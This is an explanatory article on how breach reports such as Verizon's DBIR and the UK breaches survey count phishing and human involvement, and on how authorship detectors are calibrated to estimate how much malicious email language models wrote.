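# Human error and machine-written phishing in breach reports, and what they mean for text-based detection

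## Phishing, breach reports and the two kinds of detector

Phishing is sending deceptive messages in the hope that recipients will click a link, open an attachment or type in a password. Most of it is sent by email. Organisations defend against it by training staff to recognise such messages and by running software that holds back incoming mail it rates as malicious. Some of that software relies on wording, as does much staff training, which has long taught people to be wary of spelling mistakes and odd grammar.

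Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text in many languages at very little cost. Two statements now often appear side by side in security reporting. One is that people are involved in most breaches, which in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) means 62% of them. The other is that a growing share of malicious email is machine-written, meaning that a language model produced all or most of the text. It is tempting to conclude that more employees will fall for such email and that software which looks for suspicious wording will stop working. Neither conclusion follows from the two statements alone. They leave a practical question for anyone who runs an email system: if more lures are machine-written, what changes for software that judges email by its words? (A lure is any message, call or web page that tries to get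 a person to act against their own or their employer's interest.)

### The path of one email

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an attacker who wants to get into the accounts of a mid-sized manufacturer sets up a web page that imitates its login screen and emails staff about a payroll change. If a language model drafted the email, the model's provider may have a record of the request, and at this stage nobody else except the attacker knows about it.

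The email reaches the manufacturer's mail filter, also called an email security gateway, which handles every message before delivery. The filter can examine the text, links, any attachments and the technical record of the servers that relayed the message, but it has no record of how the text was written. It then delivers, quarantines or rejects the message. If it rejects the message, the only trace is a log entry.

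If the filter delivers the email, a payroll clerk sees much less information than the filter had, just a sender's name, a subject line and a few sentences, quite possibly on a phone. The clerk may delete the email, report it, or follow the link and type in a password. If the clerk deletes it without telling anyone, the company doesn't learn that a phishing email got through.

The attacker logs in with the password and copies the personnel files. Weeks later somebody notices, and the company calls in an investigator. The investigator works backwards from the login records to the clerk's mailbox and may find the original email, if it still exists. Investigators can often establish that a phishing email came first, but it is much harder to establish whether a model wrote it, because ordinary email carries no label that identifies who or what wrote its text.

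### Phishing, pretexting and business email compromise

Verizon, an American telecommunications company, separates phishing from pretexting by timing. In phishing, the attacker sends a message and waits, while in pretexting, the attacker uses an invented scenario and interacts with the victim by phone, chat or email thread. Someone who phones an employee, claims to be from the IT help desk and asks for a password is pretexting under this scheme, even though many people call this "voice phishing".

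The distinction matters for detection because there may be no deceptive email for a mail filter to detect. Verizon describes a common attack in which the attacker signs an employee up to spam services to flood their inbox with junk, then contacts them on Microsoft Teams, posing as a helpful colleague from IT who needs access to their desktop. The persuasion happens in the chat, where a program that reads only email can't detect it.

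Business email compromise is email fraud in which the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier, usually to redirect a payment. Often the attacker continues an existing email conversation and asks for a change of bank details shortly before a transfer. In Verizon's data from email gateways, which has some 3.7 billion entries, 80% of blocked attacks were plain phishing, 10% carried malicious software, 5% tried to get the victim to phone the attacker, and 3% resembled business email compromise. Verizon treats the last two as phishing followed by pretexting, since an attacker is waiting to carry on the conversation.

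The three per cent figure is a share of the attacks that filters stopped, and it doesn't measure financial losses. IC3, the FBI's centre for complaints about internet crime, lists $3 billion in losses from business email compromise for 2025, second only to investment fraud. Language is also unusually important in detecting this type of fraud, because a request to change an account number needs no link or attachment, which leaves a filter with less to examine besides the text.

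### Incidents and breaches

In Verizon's report, known as the DBIR, "breach" has a stricter meaning than in everyday speech. An incident is a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. A breach is an incident with "confirmed disclosure—not just potential exposure—of data to an unauthorized party".

The theft of the personnel files was a breach. If the email had carried malicious software instead, and technicians had wiped the clerk's laptop before any data left it, the case would have been only an incident. If the filter had rejected the email, it would have been neither. In the 2026 edition, Verizon counts 5,302 incidents of social engineering (its category for attacks that deceive people), of which 3,814, or 72%, were breaches. The 5,302 incidents exclude the many emails that filters blocked or staff ignored, so 72% is not the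 chance that a phishing email leads to a breach.

Other publishers count differently. *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports "breaches or attacks" together and includes attempts that never got past an organisation's defences. It defines phishing as staff receiving fraudulent emails or arriving at fraudulent websites, so the payroll email counts as soon as the company knows it arrived, even if the clerk deleted it. In its separate cyber crime statistics, DSIT counts phishing only if no other crime followed from it and either an employee engaged with the message, for instance by opening an attachment, or the message targeted that organisation in particular. The same email can therefore be included in DSIT's figure for breaches or attacks but not in its cyber crime figure or the American figure.

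### Where the figures come from

Published figures on phishing come from four kinds of report, and each draws on a different stretch of the email's path.

The DBIR combines Verizon's own investigations with cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, law enforcement agencies and insurers. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents, including more than 22,000 breaches, from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Analysts convert each case into a common vocabulary called VERIS, which records who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and how. A case normally needs at least seven such details to qualify, though confirmed breaches may have fewer. Verizon excludes attacks on private individuals that have no connection to an organisation's losses.

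The result is a large collection of successful attacks that somebody noticed and that reached a contributor. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk analyst who wrote an appendix to the DBIR, warns readers against treating its percentages as probabilities. If ransomware appears in 48% of the breaches, that does not mean a company has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware attack. Verizon says that the sample is biased and does not claim that it represents all breaches.

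Victim surveys sample organisations whether or not they have had an incident. For the British survey, DSIT had interviewers question a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, mostly by telephone, and weighted the answers to match the national population. The survey can therefore support claims about businesses in general, which the DBIR cannot. However, respondents can report only what they noticed and are willing to admit. They are also poor judges of whether AI wrote an email. In follow-up interviews, DSIT found that most organisations assumed attackers were using AI in phishing emails but did not know of a specific case. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, the subject of Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), is another much-cited study of organisations that have suffered breaches.

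Security vendors count the emails themselves, and their numbers are much larger. Microsoft (2025) reports screening an average of 5 billion emails a day, and according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flagged 8.3B Phishing Emails in Q1 as QR Codes, CAPTCHAs Rise* (2026), the company flagged 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first three months of 2026. Vendor data is also available quickly. Microsoft could track the traffic of a single phishing service, Tycoon2FA, from day to day after a police-backed operation against it in March 2026. But a vendor has only its own customers' mail, and it counts a phishing email only if its filter catches it, someone reports it, or a later check finds it. The vendor may also never learn whether a delivered phishing email did any harm.

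The newest kind of report comes from AI companies, which describe the accounts they have banned. These companies have direct evidence that a model helped with an attack. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts linked to known hacking groups, whose users sought help with phishing and scripts. In at least one case, the email address behind an account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Such a match is useful because the company otherwise knows what a user asked for but has little idea what they did with the answer. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, shared data on 793 actors it had taken action against, and Verizon analysed them in the DBIR. These reports omit attackers the companies failed to notice and those who run a model on their own machines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers seldom keep to one platform and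 may use several models in one operation.

None of the four covers the whole chain from a model's output to a delivered email to a breach. Anyone claiming that AI-written phishing causes some percentage of breaches has to combine at least two of them, which usually requires an assumption.

### Two questions that a detector can answer

Almost nobody outside the AI companies has a record of how a lure was written, so everyone else has to infer it from the text. Some programs are made to do this, and they are easy to confuse with programs that look for phishing.

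A phishing detector estimates whether a message is malicious. An authorship detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text, whatever the text is for. If an accounts assistant asks a chatbot to polish a reminder about an unpaid invoice, the reminder is machine-written but honest, so an ideal authorship detector would flag it and an ideal phishing detector would not. If a criminal types a fraudulent invoice by hand, the ideal phishing detector would flag it and the ideal authorship detector would not. The two would give the same result only for machine-written fraud and for honest mail that people wrote themselves.

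A joke in a footnote to the DBIR relies on this confusion. Verizon says that, given the reported rise of AI assistance in phishing, it now advises people to look for em dashes, which many readers associate with chatbots, instead of typos. Typos never proved fraud, but they were a rough warning sign of it. An em dash is at best a hint about authorship, and many careful human writers use them. To infer that an email is malicious from the fact that a model wrote it, one would have to know how much honest mail also comes from models.

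### Measuring a detector's errors

Both kinds of detector make mistakes, and four measures describe them better than a single figure for "accuracy", which leaves out most of what matters. We first need the base rate, the share of all messages that are malicious. Microsoft's two figures allow a crude estimate. 8.3 billion phishing emails in a quarter is about 92 million a day, or just under 2% of 5 billion. The figures come from different periods and may not cover the same mail, so the estimate is good only to an order of magnitude. The table shows what an imaginary phishing detector might do with 100,000 emails at a base rate of 2%.

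| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phishing | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Legitimate | 980 | 97,020 | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious messages that the detector catches, here 1,900 of 2,000, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it wrongly flags, 980 of 98,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are malicious, 1,900 of 2,880, or 66%. About a third of the flagged messages are therefore legitimate, despite the high recall and low false positive rate.

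Precision depends heavily on the base rate. On a test collection that is half phishing, the same detector would reach a precision of 99%. If the manufacturer runs a second detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, over the 97,120 emails that the first one passed, only 100 of those emails are phishing. The second detector would catch 95 of them and raise about 970 false alarms, for a precision of 9%. That estimate is optimistic, because a filter has already failed to recognise the remaining phishing emails.

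The same arithmetic applies to an authorship detector, except that "positive" means machine-written. Its false positives are texts that people wrote, and its precision depends on how much of the mail is machine-written.

If machine-written lures lack the wording that a phishing detector learned to recognise, its recall falls. If honest senders also start writing with models, legitimate mail changes too, and the false positive rate may rise or fall. Engineers call both cases distribution shift, a change between the data a detector learned from and the data it now receives. In the table, even a drop in recall from 95% to 90% would double the number of lures that reach staff, from 100 to 200, without changing the number of false alarms.

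## How breach reports count human involvement

In the 2026 DBIR, 62% of breaches had what Verizon calls a human element, meaning that someone at the victim organisation had to do something, without intending harm, for the breach to go ahead. The meaning of this percentage depends on how analysts derive it from case files, though readers easily take it for a finding about gullible employees.

### From case file to percentage

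Verizon's investigators and some contributors record their cases directly in VERIS, the shared vocabulary for describing incidents. Other contributors use their own formats, which the DBIR team converts to VERIS. Software checks each record against the VERIS rules, and the team discusses problems with the contributors. This cycle runs nightly for about two months.

VERIS sorts the actions in a breach into seven categories: hacking, malware, social, error, misuse, physical and environmental. A breach can involve several. In the payroll case, the phishing email was a social action and the login with the clerk's password was a hacking action, so the case would count once in each category. The shares of different actions can therefore add up to far more than 100%. Verizon gives the example of five breaches that each involved phishing, a keylogger and stolen credentials, for a total of 300%.

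If an investigator could not establish a detail, it is recorded as "unknown", and the analysts leave that case out of the sample for that question. The 2026 edition bases its breakdown of broad action types on 22,624 breaches, but its breakdown of the specific kinds of asset affected on only 9,723. Applying the second breakdown to all breaches assumes that well-documented cases resemble poorly documented ones.

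### The "gating factor" test

Verizon's analysts concede in the *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* that every breach involves humans to some degree, so they count only those in which a person was a "gating factor" in one of the actions. A breach counts if someone at the organisation had to answer a phone, click on an email, visit a website or take part in some other way before it could progress. This excludes breaches in which the attacker used a chain of exploits that needed nobody's cooperation.

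When an attacker breaks in through a known software flaw on an unpatched server, the breach counts as automated. A programmer wrote the flaw and an administrator hadn't installed the fix, but neither had to do anything during the attack. If a clerk emails a salary spreadsheet to the wrong address, the breach counts as involving a human, even with no attacker, because the data would not have got out without that email.

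Verizon uses 95% confidence intervals. Roughly, such an interval is the range of true values that would fit the sample if the analysts had drawn it at random. In the 2026 edition, the margin for the full set of breaches is at most 0.9 percentage points either way, which puts the human element's share between 61.1% and 62.9%. The 2025 figure was 60%. Verizon's breakdown of that figure covers 10,798 breaches, for which the standard formula also gives a margin of about 0.9 points, or a range of 59.1% to 60.9%.

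The two ranges don't quite overlap, so Verizon calls the change "technically a statistical increase", but adds that, given the error margins, it "definitely does not warrant extensive analysis". Rounding could also exaggerate the change, since 60.4% and 61.6% would be printed as 60% and 62%. More importantly, the ranges reflect only random sampling error, not changes in who sends Verizon cases or in how its analysts label them.

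### What the 60% contains

The 2025 DBIR splits the human element into four components. DomainTools (2025), an internet intelligence company that contributes data to the report, reproduced the chart of these components, including its values.

| Component | Share of breaches | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Credential abuse | 32% | Logging in with a stolen password |
| Social actions | 23% | Phishing, pretexting |
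| Errors | 14% | Sending data to the wrong person |
| Malware interaction | 7% | Opening an infected attachment |

These shares sum to 76%, but only 60% of breaches had any human element, so some breaches had more than one component. If none had more than two, 16% of all breaches had two, which is over a quarter of those with a human element. Verizon notes considerable overlap between social actions and credential abuse, because attackers use phishing and pretexting to steal passwords that they then use. Errors seldom overlap with the other components. The payroll case would appear in the first two rows of the table but be counted only once in the 60%.

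"Human element" covers much more than "human error". VERIS defines an error as something a person did, or failed to do, incorrectly or inadvertently, and it does not count being deceived by a phone call as an error. Errors make up less than a quarter of the breaches with a human element.

Human involvement also covers more than phishing. Social actions were present in 23% of breaches, and they include pretexting and "prompt bombing", in which attackers send an employee repeated requests to approve a login. Credential abuse, the largest component, doesn't require anyone to fall for a message. Developers sometimes accidentally leave access keys in public code repositories. Other credentials come from malware that collects saved logins. In the logs of such malware, 46% of the infected machines with corporate logins were devices that the company did not manage. These cases fit the gating test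 loosely, since the employee may have done nothing on the day the attacker logged in.

Even people close to the data describe the metric too narrowly. DomainTools explains the 60% as "clicking on a phishing email or visiting a malicious website", although the chart just below puts credential abuse first. Security Magazine's *Verizon 2024 Data Breach Report shows the risk of the human element* came closer by including insider errors and people falling for social engineering, but it also left out stolen passwords.

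### Three percentages for the same year

Changes in labelling have shifted the human-involvement metric much more than a typical year of attacks does. Verizon has published three values of the metric for breaches from November 2022 to October 2023.

| Definition | Human element |
|---|---:|
| Including malicious insiders, as in earlier editions | 76% |
| Excluding malicious insiders, as printed in 2024 | 68% |
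| After the recoding of some extortion cases, as restated in 2025 | 61% |

Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) explains why its measure of the human element no longer includes employees who deliberately abused their access. Verizon had used the metric to show how much security awareness training might achieve, and such training does little to stop an employee who means to steal. Under the old definition, the share of breaches involving the human element rose slightly, from 74% in the 2023 report to 76% in the 2024 report. Under the new definition, the 2024 figure was 68%, so comparing it with the 74% printed in 2023 would wrongly suggest a six-point improvement.

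VERIS treats extortion as a social action because its social category includes intimidation as well as deception. A breach in which criminals stole files and threatened to publish them could therefore count as having a human element, even if they had got in through a software flaw without anyone's help. Extortion groups carried out many such attacks in 2023, notably through a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. In 2025, Verizon corrected the mistake by moving these cases back under ransomware, and the share of breaches with a human element for the earlier year fell to 61%.

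The correction also changed the trend. In 2024, Verizon described the metric as stable and suggested that growth in human errors and growth in automated MOVEit attacks had offset each other. The restated series declines gently from 2022, which Verizon links to the growing use of software flaws. The old 68% figure is still cited, and comparing it with the 62% for 2026 gives a six-point fall instead of the one-point rise in the restated series.

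### Which breaches reach the dataset

The organizations that contribute data to Verizon's report change between editions, and each sees a different kind of case. In the 2024 edition, errors rose to 28% of breaches after Verizon added data from several bodies that receive legally required breach notifications. Companies must tell these bodies about mishaps they might never hire a forensic investigator to examine. Verizon said the increase supported its suspicion that errors are more common than media coverage and incident-response cases suggest.

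Verizon also sorts breaches into broad patterns, and the share in the miscellaneous errors pattern fell from 25% in the 2024 edition to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. A changing mix of cases is a more plausible explanation than staff becoming three times as careful in two years. The 2025 edition attributes that year's fall to increases in almost everything else.

Comparisons between industries have a similar weakness, because industries differ in what the law requires them to report and in how much outside scrutiny they get. Verizon, which warns readers about this, found the human element in 68% of breaches in education and 54% in healthcare. With more than 1,200 breaches in each industry, chance can't explain the 14-point gap, but the gap may partly reflect these differences in reporting and scrutiny.

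Ransomware poses the opposite problem, because there is almost too much data. Criminals post their victims' names online to pressure them, so anyone can compile a long list. In the 2025 edition, attackers' announcements accounted for 96% of the recorded ways breaches came to light. Verizon included only a sample of the ransomware data available to it, so that those cases would not overwhelm the rest.

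For the 2026 edition, Verizon added contributors and collected more data in bulk from major public extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware groups. The number of breaches in the dataset rose from 12,195 to more than 22,000. The analysts acknowledge that types of breach with many samples, especially ransomware, may be overrepresented.

Bulk collection can change the human-element share even when employees behave no differently. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 breaches in a dataset have a human element. If the analysts add 1,000 victims of one campaign that exploited a software flaw, the share drops from 60% to 55%. Adding victims of a fraudulent phone call campaign would raise it instead. Readers cannot tell from the 62% headline figure alone whether the new collection raised or lowered it.

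### How attackers first got in

The DBIR's figures for initial access vectors, the first known ways attackers got in, are more useful to anyone who runs a mail filter. Verizon calculates them without breaches that came from errors or insider misuse. In 2026, software flaws led with 31%, up from 20% a year earlier. Phishing stayed at 16%, which is also relevant to whether machine-written lures deceive more people. Credential abuse accounted for 13% and pretexting for 6%. Verizon lists only selected vectors, so these shares don't sum to 100%.

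Credential abuse was the leading vector in 2025, at 22%, but fell to 13% in 2026. Part of the fall came from a change in categories, because 2026 was the first year in which Verizon tracked pretexting as a vector. If an attacker talks a help desk into resetting a password and then logs in with it, the case now counts as pretexting. Without the new category, credential abuse would have been at 16%, so the change accounts for three of the nine points. An earlier change had a larger effect. When Verizon made the vectors mutually exclusive in 2025, the previous year's figure for credential abuse dropped from 38% to 31%.

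The metric covers only the first step of a breach. Credential abuse was the first step in 13% of the 2026 breaches, but attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39%. Verizon points out that it would be a mistake for a company to read the 13% as a reason to care less about passwords.

The word "known" in the definition also matters. Investigators sometimes find that an attacker logged in with a valid password but can't discover where the password came from. It may have come from a phishing email that nobody noticed or that reached the employee somewhere the company couldn't see. Verizon says some hidden transfer of this kind always occurs between the two categories. The 16% for phishing is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

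Even if every breach in the credential category had begun with an untraced phishing message, phishing would account for 29% of initial access. That rough upper limit is still less than half of the 62%. On the recorded figures, a perfect phishing filter would have prevented the first step in about one in six breaches. It would not have stopped the first step in the 31% that began with a software flaw.

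### An official survey with a different answer

Phishing looks far more dominant in British figures. In DSIT's survey for 2025/2026, 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, and 88% of those had experienced phishing. Of the affected businesses, 51% had identified only phishing.

The gap between 88% and Verizon's 16% exists mostly because DSIT counts emails that staff merely received. Few of the British cases became breaches in Verizon's sense. Only 19% of the affected businesses reported any negative outcome, such as losing access to files or having money stolen, and the median cost of the most disruptive incident was £0. In 2% of the affected businesses, someone had altered, destroyed or taken organisational data, and 2% reported the same for personal data, though some businesses may be in both groups.

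The DSIT survey has no equivalent of the human element, so it can't confirm or refute the 62%. It does help explain what a margin of error means. For a random sample of 2,112 businesses, the simple formula gives the 43% a margin of about two points, before any allowance for weighting. Verizon's margin is less than half that, but its cases aren't a random sample, and a large sample doesn't correct for how cases came to be included.

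The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) found the statistics clear and insightful overall, but said that DSIT should state margins of error more plainly. DSIT changed the wording of the survey's main question in 2023/2024, so the overall figures are comparable only from that year on. Since then, the share of businesses reporting phishing has fallen from 42% to 38%, yet organisations in follow-up interviews felt that the volume of phishing was growing. Both could be true if fewer businesses are each receiving more phishing emails, but the difference is a reason to treat impressions of growth with caution.

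### Where "95% human error" comes from

A much higher figure than 62% has circulated for more than a decade, usually as "95% of breaches are due to human error". It comes from IBM's *Cyber Security Intelligence Index* of 2014. *"Human error" contributes to almost all cybersecurity incidents* (Colón, 2014) says the index included data on close to 1,000 of IBM's security clients in 133 countries, and that the 95% referred to incidents investigated in 2013. The index made the fairly modest claim that human error was "a contributing factor" in over 95% of those incidents, according to Duo's *Human Error Accounts for Over 95 Percent of Security Incidents, Reports IBM*.

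Other articles soon strengthened the claim. One day after Colón's article, Security Magazine's *95% of Successful Security Attacks are the Result of Human Error* (2014) presented human error as the cause rather than a contributing factor. By October, fohlhorst's *IBM says most security breaches are due to human error* (2014) had also changed "incidents" to "breaches" and added that people were the real problem.

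IBM's idea of human error was very broad. On its blog, Howarth (2014) lists misconfigured systems, poor patch management, default passwords, lost equipment and careless disclosure of information. Martin (2014), on the same blog, names opening an infected attachment or unsafe link as the most common mistake, but this is only one of many kinds of error.

Patching explains much of the gap between IBM's figure and Verizon's. If a company fails to install an update and an attacker exploits the flaw, IBM's method counts the breach as human error, while Verizon's counts it as an automated attack. Under IBM's method, many of the 31% of breaches that began with a software flaw in 2026 would count as involving human error. The two percentages are therefore compatible, and the difference between them isn't evidence that people have become more careful since 2013.

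### The objection to blaming users

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures, have a more basic objection to figures like these. They argue that blaming "human error" tends to end an inquiry at the last person who touched the system, when it should ask why the system let an ordinary action do so much damage. The payroll clerk's job is largely to open messages about pay. The click led to a breach only because the mail filter also delivered the phishing message, the login page accepted a password without a second check, and the personnel system let a new intruder copy its files unhindered. The human element metric records only the clerk's action, so a manager who sees it may buy more training without fixing the login page.

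Verizon counts a breach as involving people if somebody's action was necessary to it, whether or not that person was to blame. A footnote in the 2025 edition rejects "intern blaming" and describes employees who make mistakes as victims of complex technology. In 2026, Verizon advised companies to plan for the fact that people are not computers, and to make it as painless as possible for staff to report that they have fallen for something, so that the company can contain the damage. Analysts who left people out of the count would overlook this opportunity to limit harm.

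The DBIR also counts design faults. Most breaches through flaws in a supplier's software count towards a separate metric for third-party involvement, which reached 48% in 2026. When Verizon introduced that metric, it argued that software developers may lack the right incentives to deal with flaws that mostly hurt their customers. Misconfigurations by administrators count as errors, so the human element covers more than office staff.

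This reply defends the coding scheme better than it defends the way people use the result. Verizon itself encouraged the narrower reading in 2024 by presenting the human element as an opportunity for awareness training that might improve the outcome of more than two-thirds of breaches. Training can't plausibly do that much, since by Verizon's own account a median of 1.5% of employees still click in phishing simulations after repeated training. The largest component of the metric is credential abuse, and some of those passwords come from malware or leaks that training in spotting emails would not have prevented. A second login check makes a stolen password much less useful however the attacker got it, but only 47% of British businesses in DSIT's survey had one.

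## Estimating how much malicious email is machine-written

The human element metric is the share of breaches that needed some unintentional human involvement, so it doesn't measure how many lures a language model wrote. To estimate that, analysts usually run an authorship detector over email that a filter has already caught as malicious, then report the share that the detector flags as machine-written. This method doesn't require emails to be labeled as written by a person or a model, and it doesn't depend on victims' guesses or on what AI companies know about the accounts they ban.

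Estimates published in the first half of 2025 range from about 10% of malicious email to 83% of phishing email. The gap comes partly from differences in the detectors and in the mail examined, but much of it comes from what each analyst counted as AI use.

### How an authorship detector works

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each word that could come next, then usually choosing one of the more likely ones. One kind of detector runs a finished text through a model and records how probable each word was, given the words before it. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable, because people more often choose words to which the model assigns a low probability.

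The usual summary of these probabilities is called perplexity. For a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model was choosing between at each step. If the four words of a phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8. If the last word is instead a surprising one with a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises to 6.3.

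More recent methods compare the text with altered versions of itself. Some replace words or rephrase sentences and measure how far the probability drops, since it tends to drop more for a model's own output than for human prose. Others have a model rewrite the text and count the edits, on the theory that a model makes fewer changes to prose that resembles its own.

Another approach is to train a classifier. Developers collect texts, label each as written by a person or a model, and let a program find differences in features such as vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation. These classifiers can be very accurate on material that resembles their training data, but they can also learn differences unrelated to who or what wrote the text. If the human examples date from 2022 and the machine examples from 2025, a classifier may partly learn which scams were common in each year.

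All these methods produce a score, and an estimate can change a great deal with the threshold that someone chooses for counting a text as machine-written. Suppose 10% of a batch of malicious email is machine-written. A strict threshold might catch half of those emails (a recall of 50%) and wrongly flag 0.5% of the human-written ones (the false positive rate), for a reported share of about 5%. A moderate threshold, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%, would give 11%. A loose threshold, with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 15%, would give 23%.

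To know which of these situations they are in, analysts need human-written email to test on, and they can't be sure who wrote an email from 2025. They can be fairly sure that people wrote the email sent before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share of that older email that a detector flags is close to its false positive rate. Assuming that people wrote all of it is slightly too generous, since language models existed earlier. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on phishing by language models, lists a 2021 experiment that used GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. But any machine-written email in the older set would make the false positive rate look too high, which would lower a corrected estimate of the machine-written share.

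### Why email is difficult material

The first problem is that a detector has much less steady evidence in a short text than in a long one. One surprising word more than doubled the perplexity of a four-word phrase, but the same substitution would raise the perplexity of a 200-word email by less than 2%. The score of a short text can therefore depend on a single name or typing error. This particularly affects business email compromise, because those emails "are often short", as Verizon notes in a footnote to the 2025 DBIR. An opening message that only asks whether a colleague is at their desk contains almost nothing to measure.

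Templates cause false positives. Password-expiry notices use much the same words whoever writes them, so they are predictable even when a person wrote them. A widely copied template may also have been in the model's training data, which would make it even more predictable.

An email drafted by a person and edited by a chatbot doesn't clearly count as either human-written or machine-written. If an attacker has a chatbot correct the grammar in a clumsy draft, the idea and structure are still the attacker's, but many of the words are the chatbot's. A loose detector may label such an email machine-written when a strict one would not.

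### Measured error rates

Most tests of authorship detectors use essays, news articles and web text. For phishing, researchers at Teesside University report 96% accuracy for a classifier that judges writing style, but they tested it on only 63 emails, and GPT-4 was the only language model they used. Even if the accuracy figure covers all 63, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 87% to 98%. The classifier was also tested on separating phishing from legitimate email, whereas a prevalence estimate requires telling a model's phishing from a person's. Markers of urgency were among its most useful cues, and although they may help to identify phishing, they are not much use for telling who or what wrote it.

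Detectors did poorly in older tests. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that, by its own figures, caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. The company withdrew it six months later because of its low accuracy. Also in 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of them. People who write in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words, which lowers the perplexity of their text.

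Detectors have improved since 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones. The problem with non-native English is still relevant, because many scammers write in a second language. Their typos have the opposite effect, because misspelt words are improbable and make the text look less machine-written. It's hard to predict which effect is larger, which is a good reason to measure the false positive rate on old malicious email instead of using the rate from a test on essays.

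### From 5% to 10% in Verizon's report

In the 2025 DBIR, Verizon reported that synthetically generated text in malicious emails had doubled over the past two years, from around 5% to 10% according to DomainTools. The figures come from a single Verizon partner, unlike the breach statistics, which combine cases from many contributors.

The meaning of the 5% depends on when it was measured. Dashlane, which makes a password manager, dates the 5% to 2022 and the 10% to 2025 in *GenAI to Accelerate Internal and External Risks for Businesses*. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022, so if Dashlane has the year right, most of the 5% probably consists of human-written emails that the detector flagged by mistake. Verizon's wording, "over the past two years", suggests early 2023 instead, when attackers had had a few months to try ChatGPT. Dashlane also describes the emails as "AI-assisted",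 a broader category than synthetically generated.

If the detector's error rates are known, there is a simple way to correct for them. The emails it flags include the machine-written ones it catches and the human-written ones it mistakes for machine writing:

observed share = (true share × recall) + ((1 − true share) × false positive rate)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

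Suppose, for illustration, that the partner's detector had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%. An observed share of 5% would then imply a true share of (5 − 3) / (80 − 3), or 2.6%, and an observed 10% would imply 7 / 77, or 9.1%. The true share would have risen 3.5-fold when the reported share doubled.

The next table keeps the recall at 80% and varies the false positive rate.

| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 3% | False positive rate 5% |
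|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True share if 5% flagged | 5.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| True share if 10% flagged | 11.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Growth | 2.3-fold | 3.5-fold | from zero |

The later value is fairly stable, between about 7% and 11%, but the growth rate isn't, because the starting value is so close to the number of mistakes one would expect anyway. It is therefore safer to conclude from this data that about a tenth of malicious email was machine-written by early 2025 than that the share doubled, at least for the kind of mail this partner handles.

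A weak detector can still give a usable estimate if analysts know its error rates precisely. Each percentage point of error in the observed share shifts the corrected share by 1 / (recall − false positive rate) points. That shift is 1.3 points with the rates assumed above, but would be almost 6 with those of OpenAI's withdrawn detector. Small errors in the observed share would then make the estimate unreliable.

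The formula also assumes that the error rates stay the same from year to year, but recall may change as attackers switch to newer models and perhaps learn to edit the output. Suppose the true share rises from 10% to 15% while recall falls from 80% to 50%, with the false positive rate still at 3%. The observed share would fall from 10.7% to about 10%, and an analyst who compared only the raw figures would report that machine writing had levelled off.

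### Barracuda's results for spam and business email compromise

The most informative study is *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025), by Hao, Tran and colleagues at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, a company that sells email security. It appeared at a conference on internet measurement. Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) shows that the company's research group was already working on an authorship detector for email.

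Hao and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails that Barracuda had detected. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the emails span February 2022 to April 2025, so about ten months of them predate ChatGPT and can be used for calibration. The researchers ran three detection methods, measuring their false positive rate on this older mail and their recall on a varied set of machine-written emails that the researchers produced themselves.

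All three methods found a steady rise after ChatGPT's release. The team used the most precise one to estimate that at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise in the dataset was machine-written as of April 2025. These figures are minimums because, if a detector almost never flags human text, correcting for the machine-written text it misses means dividing the observed share by the recall, which can only raise it. At a recall of 80%, an observed share of 51% would mean a true share of about 64%, and 14% would mean 17.5%.

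The recall figure is the weaker part of the calibration. Old mail is a real sample of what human attackers wrote, but the machine-written emails come from the researchers and can only imitate what attackers get with their own choice of models and prompts. Models differ even when given the same instructions. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) collected 17,916 emails from five models, using one standard prompt template, and scored each email on eight yes-or-no qualities. The sender was credible in 78% of Claude's emails, compared with 59% of those from Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. A detector that reliably catches one model's emails may do worse on another's.

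Barracuda attributes the gap between spam and business email compromise to the care that business email compromise requires, since it usually targets a senior person with a request for money. These emails are also short, so a detector may miss more of the machine-written ones, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the detector caught 80% of machine-written spam, it would have to catch only 22% of machine-written business email compromise for the true shares to be equal. The true shares probably do differ, though perhaps by less than the measured 51% for spam and 14% for business email compromise.

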